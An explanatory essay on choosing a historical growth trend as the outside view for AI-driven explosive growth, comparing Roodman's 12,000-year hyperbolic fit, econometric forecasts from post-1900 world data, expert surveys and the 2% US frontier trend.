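# Choosing a historical growth trend as the outside view for AI-driven growth

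## What is an outside view, and which growth trends could supply one?

Economists forecasting the size of the world economy several decades ahead usually start with its past growth. They measure the economy by gross world product (GWP), the inflation-adjusted value of everything the world produces in a year. GWP has grown by about 3% a year since 1900. Some forecasters now ask whether advanced artificial intelligence could raise that rate about tenfold, and their answers depend heavily on which part of the past they extrapolate.

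In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), Tom Davidson defined "explosive growth" as GWP growth above 30% a year and asked how likely it is before 2100. He wrote the report for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation that funds work on risks from AI. His colleague Ajeya Cotra had estimated a chance of about 80% that AI able to push growth to 20–30% a year would arrive by 2100. Davidson wanted to find out whether the economic record gave strong reason to expect growth of 3% a year for the rest of the century, because her estimate would then have to be wrong.

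The forecasts Davidson reported in 2021 vary widely with the data and model used. David Roodman, also at Open Philanthropy, had fitted a curve to gross world product since 10,000 BCE, and his model gives a 50% chance that explosive growth begins by 2043 and a 90% chance that it begins by 2065. Davidson built a variant that starts from the growth rate of recent decades and gives old data less weight, and it gives a 50% chance by 2093. Econometric models that use only data since 1900 put average growth to 2100 at about 2% a year, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. Growth of 30% a year is more than 25 standard deviations above that mean, so its probability under these models is practically zero.

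### Outside views and reference classes

All of these forecasts extend a record of past growth and set aside what is particular about AI. Forecasters call this an outside view, an idea from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, separated what a forecaster knows about the case at hand, such as the plot and author of a new novel, from what she knows about how similar cases turned out, such as the usual sales of novels. They argued that people rely on the details of the case even when those details are scanty and good statistics exist. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid choices and bold forecasts*, blamed the same habit for the overoptimistic forecasts of decision makers, who anchor on their own plans and neglect past statistics.

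In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman describes a team he assembled in Israel in the 1970s to write a school curriculum and textbook on decision making. After about a year of work, he asked everyone to guess how long a finished draft would take, and the guesses ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert, whose own guess had been in line with the rest, how similar teams had fared. About 40% had never finished, and the rest had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team completed its book eight years later.

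The figure from the other teams is what Kahneman calls the baseline prediction, the forecast someone would make knowing only the category to which a case belongs. Details come in afterwards, as adjustments. Kahneman and Tversky had a formula for the size of the adjustment:

forecast = class average + ρ × (own estimate − class average)

Here ρ is the correlation between the forecaster's earlier predictions and the outcomes. If ρ is zero, her impressions of the case have no predictive value and she should forecast the class average. A publisher can work out ρ from old sales figures. Nobody can do that for growth up to 2100, because the outcomes aren't known yet, so how far to adjust the baseline for arguments about AI is a matter of judgment.

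The baseline depends on the reference class, the set of past cases that the forecaster counts as similar. Kahneman concedes that the close match in his own story was a fluke, and claims only that the outside view shows roughly where the answer lies "if the reference class is properly chosen". Choosing the class is easy for textbook teams but harder in general. Kahneman and Tversky illustrated the difficulty with the sales of a new book. A publisher could compare the book with others by the same author, others on the same topic, or all hard-cover novels. The widest class supplies the most data but includes books that have little in common. The author's own books resemble the new one most closely, but it could easily sell more or fewer copies than any of them did.

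This trade-off is awkward for growth forecasters because there is only one world economy. Their reference class has to be a stretch of a single history, which they choose by picking a starting date and a measure of output. Twelve thousand years of GWP is a wide class that mixes early farmers, empires and factories. United States output per person since 1870 is a narrow class that is recent and much better measured, but it covers one country and only about twice as many years as a forecast from 2021 to 2100.

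Kahneman and Tversky added two cautions that bear on forecasts of this length. First, long-term forecasting always lacks directly relevant statistics because the outcomes lie in the distant future, so the forecaster has to estimate those statistics from present figures and a judgment about the trend. Second, forecasts made with their method will very rarely predict an outcome beyond everything previously observed. They accepted this limitation because a forecaster who tries to catch the rare exceptions will raise many false alarms. Explosive growth would be such an exception. Davidson notes that even China, during its fastest decades of catching up with richer countries, never sustained growth above 10% a year.

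The label "outside view" does not favour one growth model over another. Roodman presented his model in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), whose subtitle includes the words "an outside view". Yet in a discussion of an essay by the researcher Ben Garfinkel, who disputes the evidence for steady acceleration before the industrial revolution, Roodman warned against taking the distinction between inside and outside views too seriously. Arguably, his own curve, the rival model in which growth jumped a few times from one steady rate to another, and a forecast based on the growth of bacteria are all outside views. He thought it better to learn from all of them, whatever they are called.

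### Growth rates, doubling times and the shapes of curves

Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, a plain-language companion to his longer report, gives a simple identity for gross world product:

GWP = number of people × average income per person

GWP can double because the population doubles or because everyone earns twice as much. For small changes the growth rates add, so if population grows 1% a year and income per person grows 2%, output grows about 3%.

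Output per person leaves out the part of growth that comes from having more people. Economists pay special attention to it at the "frontier", the most technologically advanced economies, usually represented by the United States. A poorer country can grow by adopting machines and methods that already exist elsewhere, but a frontier country has to rely much more on new ones, so its growth is a better guide to how fast technology is advancing.

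Because growth compounds, doubling times convey the difference between rates better than percentages do. At a growth rate g, the doubling time is ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + g), or roughly 70 divided by the rate in percent.

| Growth per year | Time to double | Size after ten years, starting from 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | about 2,300 years | 100.3 |
| 0.3% | about 230 years | 103 |
| 3% | about 23 years | 134 |
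| 30% | about 2.6 years | 1,379 |

Davidson illustrates the last row with the electrification of factories and homes in Britain and the United States, which ran from about 1880 to 1950 and would have taken seven years at ten times the pace. The spread of mobile phones, from the first commercial handset in 1983 to some 3.5 billion smartphone users in 2021, would have taken about four years. The threshold applies to total output, so some fields could lag (he mentions fundamental physics) as long as others made up the difference.

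Davidson's definition varies slightly. He mostly uses GWP, but for his own probabilities he uses output per person and requires the fast growth to last more than ten years. Switching to output per person matters little at growth rates this high, since population growth adds only about a percentage point. The ten-year requirement is more demanding because it excludes brief spikes and rebounds from disasters.

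The disagreement between the trends is about the shape of the growth curve. Exponential growth runs at a constant percentage rate, so the doubling time never changes, and on a chart with a logarithmic scale it makes a straight line. Under super-exponential growth the percentage rate itself rises and the line bends upward. Hyperbolic growth is a particular kind of super-exponential growth, in which the rate rises with the size of the economy. One equation covers both the exponential and the hyperbolic case:

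growth rate = s × Y^B

Y is output, and s and B are constants. If B is zero, the growth rate doesn't depend on the size of the economy, and growth is exponential. If B is above zero, growth speeds up as the economy gets larger, and the curve reaches infinity at a finite date.

The case B = 1 shows why. Its solution is Y = a ÷ (b − t), where t is the current year, b is a fixed future date and a is a constant. Output doubles whenever the time remaining until b halves. If b is 1,000 years away, the first doubling takes 500 years, the next 250 and the one after that 125, so infinitely many doublings fit into the 1,000 years. *The World Population Singularity* applies this formula to world population and notes that the doubling time falls linearly.

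No economy can produce an infinite amount, so any such curve stops being a usable description at some point before b. Davidson does not think this rules the model out, because economists intend growth models to hold only within limits, and a model may still be informative before it reaches them. In some other super-exponential models, the growth rate rises without bound while output stays finite at every date.

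### Three candidate trends

The long-run hyperbolic fit is Roodman's curve through the longest candidate series, which runs from 10,000 BCE to 2019. In an article for Open Philanthropy, he explained that he chose output over population because he thinks it better indicates the capacity for innovation, and that he did not go back a million years or more because the numbers become especially conjectural. Annual growth in this series took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3%, then only a few hundred to reach 3%. Naively continuing the pattern implies another tenfold rise, to 30%, within a few decades. The fitted curve reaches infinity in about 2047.

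When past cases look too different to compare, Kahneman and Tversky suggested changing the quantity to be forecast. For example, development projects in different technologies have little in common in their costs, but their percentage cost overruns are easier to compare. A similar switch for growth helps to explain why this series leads to such a different conclusion from the others. The world economy has never sustained a growth rate near 30%, but its growth rate has already increased tenfold twice. Both observations come from the same history, and Kahneman and Tversky's method does not by itself determine whether to use growth rates or changes in them.

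Starting the series in 1900 removes most of the acceleration. World output has grown by about 3% a year since then, doubling every 20 to 30 years. At that rate, the world economy would be about ten times as large in 2100 as in 2021. At 30% a year, the same increase would take about nine years. The trend is only roughly exponential. According to Davidson, growth rose between 1900 and 1960, as more poorer countries began to catch up.

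The two percent frontier trend is steadier. United States output per person has grown by an average of about 2% a year since 1870, which doubles incomes every 35 years, and its path on a logarithmic chart is close to a straight line. Davidson sees no sign in this trend that growth is speeding up and, if anything, sees some recent slowing.

World output has grown faster than frontier output per person because population has grown and because poorer countries have at times grown faster than the frontier by adopting techniques that richer countries already use. Neither source can be relied on indefinitely. Catch-up growth ends once a country has caught up, and the United Nations projects that population growth will slow significantly over this century. Extending 3% growth in world output to 2100 is therefore a stronger assumption than extending 2% growth in frontier output per person, though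 both rates are far below 30%. The frontier series is also the better test of whether technological progress has sped up, because a rise in world growth like that of 1900 to 1960 can happen without faster growth at the frontier.

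## Why does a curve fitted to 12,000 years of output predict explosive growth within decades?

Over 12,000 years, the growth rate of world output has risen along with output itself, and Roodman based his forecast on that relationship. His curve is the equation introduced above, g = s × Y^B, where g is the growth rate. The forecast depends heavily on the exponent B, which measures how strongly the growth rate responds to the size of the economy.

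Roodman estimates B at 0.55 for GWP since 10,000 BCE. Each doubling of output therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.55, or about 1.46, so the growth rate doubles every time output grows by a factor of about 3.5.

### Why growth might rise with output

The economic argument for a positive B is that people can share ideas without using them up. Any number of farmers can use the same method of ploughing, though they can't all plough the same plot. An economy that doubles its workers, machines and skills should therefore double its output, and one that also doubles its technology should quadruple it.

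Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, imagines an economy with one unit of each of two inputs that produces one unit of output a year. Over a generation it invests enough to raise both inputs to two units, so output rises to 2 × 2 = 4. Investment is then four times as large, so over the next generation each input gains four units and reaches six, and output rises to 6 × 6 = 36. Output grew fourfold in the first generation and ninefold in the second.

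Standard growth models rule out this acceleration by assumption. In Robert Solow's 1950s model, technology and the labour force grow at fixed rates regardless of output, so the economy settles into steady growth. Roodman let output feed back into every input, including technology and population. He found that the economy then almost never settles into steady growth, and that it explodes under broadly plausible parameter values. This can happen even when each new idea is harder to find than the last, because the resources available for research grow too.

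The curve has some grounding in economic theory, but that theory assumes that population responds to output, which has been doubtful since birth rates began to fall in richer countries in the late nineteenth century.

The economist Michael Kremer tested a similar idea on population in 1993. He mostly assumed that extra output had supported more people, with income per person staying near subsistence, so population could stand in for the size of the economy. Using a series that goes back a million years, he related the population's growth rate over each interval to its size at the start. Roodman cites two of Kremer's estimates of B, 1.03 and 1.22, the second from data ending in 1960. A value of 1 means that the growth rate is proportional to population, so doubling the population doubles its growth rate. Roodman's own method gives 0.56 for population since 10,000 BCE, about half Kremer's lower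 figure. Both found a positive B, but they disagree considerably about how fast growth accelerates.

### From the equation to a date

The forecast is easiest to follow through the reciprocal of the growth rate, 1/g. Since g = s × Y^B, the reciprocal equals Y^(−B) ÷ s. Its rate of change over time is

d(1/g)/dt = −B × Y^(−B−1) ÷ s × dY/dt

Output rises each year by g × Y, which is s × Y^(1+B). Substituting this for dY/dt cancels everything except −B, which leaves

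1/g(t) = 1/g(0) − B × t

The reciprocal falls in a straight line, losing B every year, and the growth rate becomes infinite when the line reaches zero.

Roodman's estimate of s is 0.000147, with output in billions of 1990 dollars. World output in 2019 was about $73,640 billion on his figures, so the equation gives a growth rate of about 7%. The reciprocal of the growth rate falls by 0.55 a year. It starts at 14.3 and takes 20 years to reach 3.3, which corresponds to 30% growth, in about 2039. It reaches zero about six years later, so the equation predicts infinite output in about 2045. Growth on this path is 11% after ten years and nearly 190% after twenty-five. Output needs to increase only about 14-fold for growth to go from 7% to 30%.

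The time left until 30% growth depends only on B and the starting rate, so the 12,000 years of history affect the forecast only by fixing those two numbers. B need not be precise for the answer to come out in decades. If the starting rate is 7%, a B of 0.63 gives about 17 years and a B of 0.43 gives about 25. The starting rate matters more. The world economy grew by 2.9% in 2019, and starting from recent growth instead of 7% delays the dates by decades.

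### Random shocks and the range of dates

Real economies suffer plagues, wars and financial crises, and a smooth curve leaves no room for them. Roodman therefore added two terms to the equation. One is a constant, δ, for the gradual loss of productive capacity, as when people forget what earlier generations knew. The other is a random shock at every instant:

dY = (s × Y^(1+B) + δ × Y) dt + σ × √(Y × Y^(1+B)) dW

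Here dt is a tiny step of time, dW is a random draw with an average of zero, and σ sets the size of the shocks. Economists use similar equations to model share prices and interest rates. A shock has lasting effects because a smaller economy grows more slowly. In a simulated history, a plague can delay the industrial take-off by centuries, and an early run of good luck can bring it forward by thousands of years.

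Roodman chose this form for the shocks because it gives exact formulas for the probability of any later level of output. But this form uses the same B for both growth and the size of the shocks, and he acknowledges that the model may therefore misjudge how random history has been.

The formulas let him calculate, for any trial values of s, B, δ and σ, how probable each recorded level of output was given the one before it. He then picked the values that made the whole recorded sequence most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. He gave the oldest observations about a third of the weight of modern ones because they are much less certain. To compare his method with Kremer's, he generated artificial histories with B set to 0.55 and estimated B from them using each method. The estimates from Kremer's method were nearly three times as scattered as his own.

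The results depend on which observations go in. Roodman ran four versions:

| Data | Estimated B | Median year of infinity |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 million BCE, annual after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
| From 1 million BCE, every ten years after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| From 10,000 BCE, annual after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 |
| From 10,000 BCE, every ten years after 1950 | 0.55 | 2047 |

He mildly prefers the last because it leaves out the time before language, when innovations may have spread quite differently. It also leaves out most of the year-to-year ups and downs since 1950, which he suspects bias B downwards. The choice matters because using annual data instead delays the predicted date of infinite output by 26 years.

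Changes to the ancient figures had less effect. When Roodman cut the oldest figures by more than half, with smaller cuts for later ones, the predicted date moved from 2047 to 2050. When he raised the figures on the same sliding scale, it moved to 2043. These tests shift the level of the whole ancient series, so they don't show whether growth was accelerating before 1800, which some historians and forecasters doubt.

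Given a starting value for output and a set of estimates, Roodman's model produces a probability distribution for the date when output reaches infinity. With his preferred estimates and output in 2019, the waiting time is roughly 650 years divided by a gamma-distributed random number with a mean of about 24. The median wait is about 28 years, which gives a date of 2047. About 10% of paths reach infinity by 2041 and 90% by 2056. The late dates are further from the median than the early ones because a setback shrinks the economy, which slows its later growth.

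That spread comes from the shocks alone. The constants are also uncertain, and Roodman puts the 95% range for the median date at plus or minus 16 years. On the smooth curve, output reaches infinity about six years after growth reaches 30%, so a median of 2047 for infinity is roughly consistent with Davidson's median of 2043 for the start of explosive growth.

Roodman had hoped that randomness would make infinite output possible but avoidable. Instead, his model put the chance that output never explodes, starting from its 2019 level, at about 1 in 10^69. He points out that his simulations allow for shocks and for errors in the estimated constants, but not for the equation being wrong. The figure therefore applies only if the equation holds, and anyone who gives even a 1% chance to growth following some other pattern can ignore it.

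Davidson also reproduces a chart by Roodman on which a plain power law, without shocks, reaches infinity in 2047. The chart doesn't independently confirm that date, because its horizontal axis counts the years remaining before 2047, which Roodman took from the median of the model with shocks. Output on the line reaches $500 trillion in 2037, ten times its 2007 level, and $30.7 quadrillion at the start of 2046.

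### How closely the curve follows the record

The line runs so close to the data on that log-log chart that the agricultural and industrial revolutions look like small deviations. The model with shocks also fits well. In simulations that start in 10,000 BCE, actual output stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of simulated output.

But large errors in growth rates can be hard to see on a logarithmic chart of output, and the forecast depends on growth rates. The table compares the rate that Roodman's preferred estimates imply at several dates with the average growth in his data over the period after each date.

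| Period | Growth implied at the start | Actual average growth |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BCE | 0.02% | 0.005% |
| 1–1000 CE | 0.16% | 0.04% |
| 1000–1500 | 0.21% | 0.17% |
| 1820–1870 | 0.56% | 0.84% |
| 1870–1913 | 0.71% | 2.1% |
| 1950–1960 | 1.7% | 4.7% |
| 1990–2000 | 4.1% | 3.1% |
| 2010–2019 | 6.0% | 3.6% |

The equation matches the overall rise in growth rates, from hundredths of a percent to several percent, but it is often wrong by a factor of two to four. It also errs in the same direction for long periods. Growth was slower than the equation implies in the first millennium, much faster from the early nineteenth century to the 1960s, and slower again since about 1980.

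Roodman found the same pattern with a stricter test, in which he fitted the model only to the data before each date and checked how unusual the next observation was. Output in 1820 fell at the 95th percentile of what the earlier data implied. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, although the model had by then been fitted to earlier industrial growth. The observations since 1990 all fell at low percentiles. He concludes that nineteenth-century growth probably broke with the past, and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than the earlier record suggests.

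These runs affect the forecast because the model treats each shock as independent of the last. It therefore predicts that growth will return to the curve at once, even after decades below it. But in Roodman's own statistical check on the preferred version, independent shocks would produce runs like these less than 1% of the time. Whatever has held growth below the curve since 1980 may well persist, in which case the forecast dates are too early and the range around them is too narrow.

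Roodman also tested the model against exponential growth and decisively rejected the exponential alternative. But that alternative assumes one growth rate for the whole 12,000 years, which few people would defend. The test doesn't show that a smooth acceleration fits better than a few jumps between steady growth rates.

The version that starts a million years ago has a further problem. When fitted with annual data after 1950, it gives a 98% chance that an economy the size of humanity's in 1 million BCE never takes off. Roodman offers two explanations. Humanity may have been lucky, and only the lucky cases have anyone to study growth. Or the model may be substantially incomplete, "which surely it is". It has only one variable, so it can't represent the long period when population growth kept absorbing gains in output.

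### How Roodman reads the infinity

Roodman doesn't expect output to become infinite. He cites the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who hold that an infinity in a model marks the point where something the model leaves out begins to matter. He considers several things his own model leaves out.

The equation ignores time lags by treating innovation as a continuous flow that spreads around the world instantly. That may be a tolerable approximation when growth is 1% a year, but not when it is 1% an hour. Allowing for delays would remove the infinity, but it would not stop output from becoming enormous. If output does grow that much, he thinks artificial intelligence is the most plausible cause, since machines that can plan and act as well as people would open up major new ways of producing things.

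His models also leave out changes in behaviour. Their constants fix how much people invest and how much damage the economy does to its surroundings, but people would change both as conditions changed. He sees this as a reason to read the results as showing the direction in which the economy is heading.

Last, the main model ignores nature, though output depends on energy and materials. In a simulated economy with several inputs, treating land and other resources as a fixed stock didn't prevent an explosion. In another version, resources regenerated by 0.1% a year while economic activity used them up. The regeneration at first helped the economy and brought the take-off forward by about 1,000 years. But as output soared, it consumed resources much faster than they could recover, and their collapse took output down to zero.

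Roodman chose the numbers in this simulation for illustration and did not estimate them from data, so it isn't evidence of how likely a collapse is. He concludes from it only that a model in which growth accelerates for thousands of years need not end in infinite output, so the infinities in simpler versions aren't enough reason to reject all models of accelerating growth.

The collapse also supports his broader reading that the human economy is unstable. When an economy's growth depends on its size, small differences can matter greatly. In an earlier pair of simulations, he gave two economies the same population and almost identical stocks of technology, capital and skills, with 0.03117 units of each in one and 0.03107 in the other. The first exploded in about 1800, and the second dwindled away. He takes the forecast of infinity as a warning that output could "spike or plunge or follow a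 complicated path in between", and that the steady growth of the last two centuries may be less secure than it looks.

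## What do forecasts built on world growth since 1900 predict?

The 3% average for world output since 1900 hides a rise to nearly 5% a year in the 1950s and a slowdown afterwards.

Part of that pattern comes from population and the rest from income per person. *An Econometric Model of International Long-run Growth Dynamics* (Müller, Stock and Watson, 2019) compiles data on income per person for 113 countries that account for 96% of world output. The table shows average annual growth in income per person, in percent. The OECD is a group of mostly rich countries.

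| Period | United States | OECD | Other countries | All countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1901–1930 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 1931–1960 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 1961–1990 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 1991–2017 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 3.0 | 1.9 |

The early rows are less reliable because only 36 to 52 of the countries have data before 1950. Between the last two rows, world growth per person barely changed, but growth in the OECD halved while growth elsewhere rose by almost half. Catch-up growth in poorer countries offset most of the slowdown in rich ones.

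Much of the demand for growth forecasts to 2100 comes from climate economics, because the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide depends partly on how rich the world is when the damage occurs. Economists make these forecasts with statistical models of the growth rate, with models that calculate output from its inputs, and by asking experts.

### Statistical models of the growth rate

Most year-to-year changes in growth come from recessions and recoveries, which help little in predicting growth over the next century. Low-frequency econometrics filters them out. Müller and Watson (2016), in *Measuring Uncertainty about Long-Run Predictions*, reduced each series to its average and twelve smooth waves, the shortest of which has a cycle of about eleven years in data since 1947. They then calculated the range of future averages consistent with slow movements of that size.

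For United States output per person since 1947, this gives a two-in-three chance that growth over 75 years will average between 1.5% and 2.4% a year. Data going back to 1901 widen the range to 1.4–2.7%, because growth was much more volatile before the Second World War. None of Müller and Watson's 90% ranges for 75 years goes above 3.3%, including a cautious version that allows for long slumps.

Davidson found two applications of this approach to the whole world, and he sums up their structure in one equation:

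g(t) = μ + u(t)

Here g(t) is growth per person in year t, μ is a constant, and u(t) is a departure from μ that averages zero in the long run. Growth can stay above or below μ for a long time, but it does not tend to keep rising.

In the version by Müller and colleagues, growth in the trend shared by all countries returns to a long-run average, μ, of about 1.9%, and they assume that half of any departure from μ fades within 50 to 150 years. If trend growth drifted up to 3.9% and the half-life were a century, the best forecast would be 2.9% a hundred years later and 2.4% two hundred years later. Each country's income also moves towards the shared trend, though some countries take centuries to close half the gap.

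The model forecasts that world income per person will grow 2.0% a year over the next 100 years, enough to raise average income more than sevenfold. The 67% range is 1.1% to 3.0%, or roughly one standard deviation on either side, so 30% growth lies far outside the forecast. Davidson points out that the model can produce explosive growth only if μ has always been enormous and u(t) has happened to cancel it for over a century.

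The data barely constrain how far trend growth can drift, however. Müller and colleagues started from a prior that the slow departures have a standard deviation of about one percentage point, and 118 years of data left it almost unchanged. Reducing that standard deviation by half narrowed the 67% range for world growth to 1.5–2.9%, and increasing it by half widened the range to 0.7–3.1%. They acknowledge that others might reasonably choose a different prior. None of the values they tried comes close to making 30% growth possible, but the exact number of standard deviations shouldn't be taken literally.

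Forecasts of this kind have a fairly good record. Using only data from 1901 to 1946, Müller and Watson got a 67% range of 0.1% to 3.7% for average US growth per person over the next 46 years, and actual growth averaged 2.1%. Lunsford and West (2021), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, ran similar tests on many countries with horizons of up to 50 years. For several models, the 68% ranges for growth per person contained the outcome about 68% of the time in the median country.

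The errors were mostly overestimates of growth. Müller and colleagues refitted their model to data ending in 1977, 1987 and 1997 and made six forecasts of the shared trend. Actual growth fell below the median forecast every time, though the forecasts overlap and so provide less evidence than six independent ones would. The model fitted to data through 1977 also overestimated how well individual countries would do relative to the trend. These tests are good reason to trust the method while growth behaves as it did in the twentieth century. They can't show how it would perform during a lasting acceleration, because the test periods contain none.

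### Models that build output from its inputs

Davidson's impression is that economists hold growth models in higher regard than purely statistical forecasts, because growth models can use more kinds of evidence and more theory. The simplest version is

Y = A × K^α × L^β

Y is output, K is capital (such as machines and buildings) and L is labour. A is total factor productivity, which measures how much output an economy gets from given amounts of capital and labour. The exponents α and β usually add up to 1, so doubling both capital and labour doubles output.

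To project the economy forward, the forecaster takes the growth of L from the United Nations' population projections and lets A grow at its average rate since 1900. Capital grows by whatever people invest, minus what wears out:

change in K = s × Y − d × K

where s is the share of output invested and d is the share of capital that wears out each year.

One step with round numbers shows how this works. Let Y be 100 and K be 300, with α = 1/3 and β = 2/3. People invest 25% of output and 5% of capital wears out, so K rises by 25 − 15 = 10, to 310. If A and L both grow by 1%, next year's output is

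100 × 1.01 × (310/300)^(1/3) × 1.01^(2/3) ≈ 102.8

Output has grown by 2.8%. Repeating the step many times gradually lowers growth to about 2.5%, of which 1% comes from the larger workforce and 1.5% from growth in output per person.

More investment doesn't change that long-run rate. If people invested 50% of output instead, growth would jump to about 5.5% in the first year. But each additional machine adds less than the last, and with a larger stock, more machines wear out each year, so growth would fall back towards 2.5%. With the workforce still growing at 1%, long-run growth of 30% would require A to grow by about 18% a year. The forecaster chooses the growth rate of A before running the model, so the model predicts explosive growth only if she has already assumed it.

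Published projections usually treat each country separately and let poorer ones catch up, and some add education or energy as inputs. But Davidson found that most assume frontier productivity will keep growing at about its recent average rate, which limits every country's long-run growth. A 2012 model by Foure is a partial exception. It lets frontier productivity grow faster when more people have higher education, but because it draws only on data since 1900, the gains it predicts are moderate and bounded.

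These models typically project growth per person of 1–3% a year to 2100. The ones Davidson reviewed give single estimates rather than probabilities. Forecasters express uncertainty by running several scenarios, for instance with faster or slower catch-up by poorer countries. None of these scenarios includes explosive growth, but the models don't estimate how likely it is.

### Asking economists

Experts can allow for a break in the trend even when their models can't. Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus (2018) therefore compared expert forecasts with low-frequency econometrics in *Uncertainty in forecasts of long-run economic growth*, and found that both implied much more uncertainty than studies of climate damage usually assumed.

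Christensen and colleagues surveyed 13 economists nominated by their peers, including three of the ten highest-ranked in the world. Each gave a median for average growth per person up to 2100, along with 10th, 25th, 75th and 90th percentiles. For each percentile, the researchers averaged the answers after trimming the extremes, and then fitted a normal distribution to the results. The average forecast for 2010–2100 was 2.06% a year, with a standard deviation of 1.12 percentage points. The combined 10th and 90th percentiles were about 0.6% and 3.5%.

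Growth of 30% lies about 25 standard deviations above that mean too. Davidson relies on the simpler fact that no expert gave a 90th percentile above 6%. He argues that an expert who thought explosive growth had more than a 10% chance would have given a higher figure. He concludes that the experts put the chance below 10%, and probably below 1%.

That argument doesn't quite work for explosive growth that starts late in the century. If income per person grew by 2% a year until 2090 and by 30% a year for the last ten years, the average for 2010–2100 would be only about 4.8%. An expert could give that outcome more than a 10% chance and still keep her 90th percentile under 6%. Few probably did, since the combined 90th percentile was 3.5%. But a question about average growth over 90 years is not a very good way to learn what people think about a sudden acceleration near the end.

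Davidson has other reservations about the survey. When people give a range they think has an 80% chance of containing the answer, it usually contains the answer much less often than that. The researchers warned the experts about this bias and gave them practice questions, but it is hard to remove. The experts also rated their own expertise at about 6 out of 10, where 5 meant having studied the subject without specialising in it and 10 meant being a leading expert. Davidson takes this as a sign that no established group of specialists has thought hard about growth over such a long period. He also doesn't know how the experts reached their answers. If they relied heavily on models fitted to data since 1900, their forecasts share those models' weaknesses and add little independent evidence. He still considers the survey the strongest evidence against explosive growth that mainstream forecasting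 offers.

A later survey with a stricter procedure reached similar conclusions. For *The Social Cost of Carbon*, Rennert, Prest and colleagues (2021) interviewed ten economists in 2019 and 2020, including Daron Acemoglu, Erik Brynjolfsson, Robert Gordon and Chad Jones. Nine of them answered eleven questions whose answers the researchers already knew, and the main combined forecast used only the six economists whose stated ranges proved statistically accurate. In that forecast, long-run growth per person had a 1% chance of falling below −0.6% a year and a 1% chance of exceeding 4.4%.

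Rennert and colleagues had extended the model by Müller and colleagues to 2300, and they also used the survey to trim its forecasts. A few simulated countries grew by more than 5% a year throughout, which would bring average income above $10 billion per person. The researchers thought such paths came from the model's mathematical form and had no basis in the data. They capped growth over any number of years at the fastest rate any country had sustained for that long, or at 5.1%, the top of the survey's range, whichever was higher. The record over 50 years, for example, is 7.0% a year, set by Equatorial Guinea from 1958 to 2008.

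The cap affected fewer than 1% of the simulated values at the top, and it makes sense for estimating climate damage. It also rules out decades of growth near 30%, because the researchers decided in advance that the future would stay within historical limits or the experts' range. *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* uses the resulting projections over about 300 years.

More recent baselines for the United States are lower still. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) reports that government agencies and private forecasters typically expect output to grow by 1.7% a year in the long run. The experts surveyed for the paper expect around 4% if AI progresses rapidly.

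### Whether the models assume their answer

Davidson mainly objects that the statistical models and the growth models rule out rising growth by assumption, whatever the data. If someone fitted μ + u(t) to a series in which growth clearly accelerated, the fitted model would still have a constant long-run average, and the recent high growth would count as a departure that would fade. Müller and Watson state a similar restriction in a footnote. Their method lets growth wander but excludes any steady upward or downward trend in it, a restriction they consider plausible for a variable such as output per person.

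The usual reply is that data since 1900 contain no sustained acceleration, so a model of those data doesn't need to allow for one. Davidson accepts that this can be a valid choice, and the table of growth by period gives it some support. In the OECD column, growth more than doubled, from 1.2% to 2.9%, by 1990 and then fell to 1.4%. An economist looking at that column in 1990 might well have expected growth to keep rising, but a model in which growth returns to a constant average would have predicted a fall.

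The reply justifies the models as descriptions of the twentieth century, but not their near-zero probability of explosive growth. That probability, like Roodman's 1 in 10^69, holds only if growth keeps following the same equation. If a forecaster sees a 5% chance that the constant-average assumption will fail this century, and a 20% chance of explosive growth if it does, her overall probability is at least 1%. The models can't be used to judge whether 5% is reasonable.

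Davidson suggests a fairer test, though he didn't run it. A forecaster could add a parameter that lets growth speed up or slow down over time, as Roodman's B does, and estimate it from the data since 1900. He suspects the estimate would favour growth that gradually slows, with a small probability of slight acceleration. Even slight acceleration eventually leads to explosive growth, so the probability of explosive growth would be small but not negligible.

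All the forecasts he found, in what he describes as a brief search, use data from after 1900, and many use only data from after 1950. He thinks their methods would plausibly be good enough if we could be confident that this century will resemble the last.

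## How strong is the evidence from 150 years of two percent growth in the richest economies?

A lasting acceleration in technology should be easiest to see in output per person in the richest economies, because this measure leaves out most of the effect of population growth and catch-up growth. Davidson would give this series more weight than the 12,000-year one when forecasting the near future, because its data are more recent and of higher quality.

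The growth economist Charles Jones has often based arguments on how steady US growth has been. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he puts it at roughly 2% a year for 150 years. The managing editor of the journal that published the essay quotes its main argument in a Conversable Economist blog post, *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026). The argument is that many major inventions apparently left the long-run growth rate unchanged. Thomas Edison was only starting his experiments with electric lighting in the 1870s, and fifty years later electricity had transformed factories and cities. Engines, antibiotics, transistors, personal computers and the internet also changed how people lived, and some inventions even made research itself more productive, for instance through better scientific instruments.

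A small lasting change in the growth rate would be easy to spot in a series this long. If electrification had permanently raised growth from 2% to 2.5% in 1920, income per person would now be more than 60% above the 2% trend.

In his review of Davidson's report, the economist Benjamin Jones offers a reason why rapid progress in one field does so little for overall growth. The number of calculations a dollar can buy has grown by more than 30% a year, but the price of a calculation has fallen just as quickly, so computing hasn't taken over the economy. Likewise, farming once made up about half of US output and now makes up a couple of percent, because farmers became so productive. People spend a growing share of their money on things that improve slowly, such as travelling across town or having a broken limb treated, and this holds back average growth. Jones considers economic growth of 30%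 a year very unlikely.

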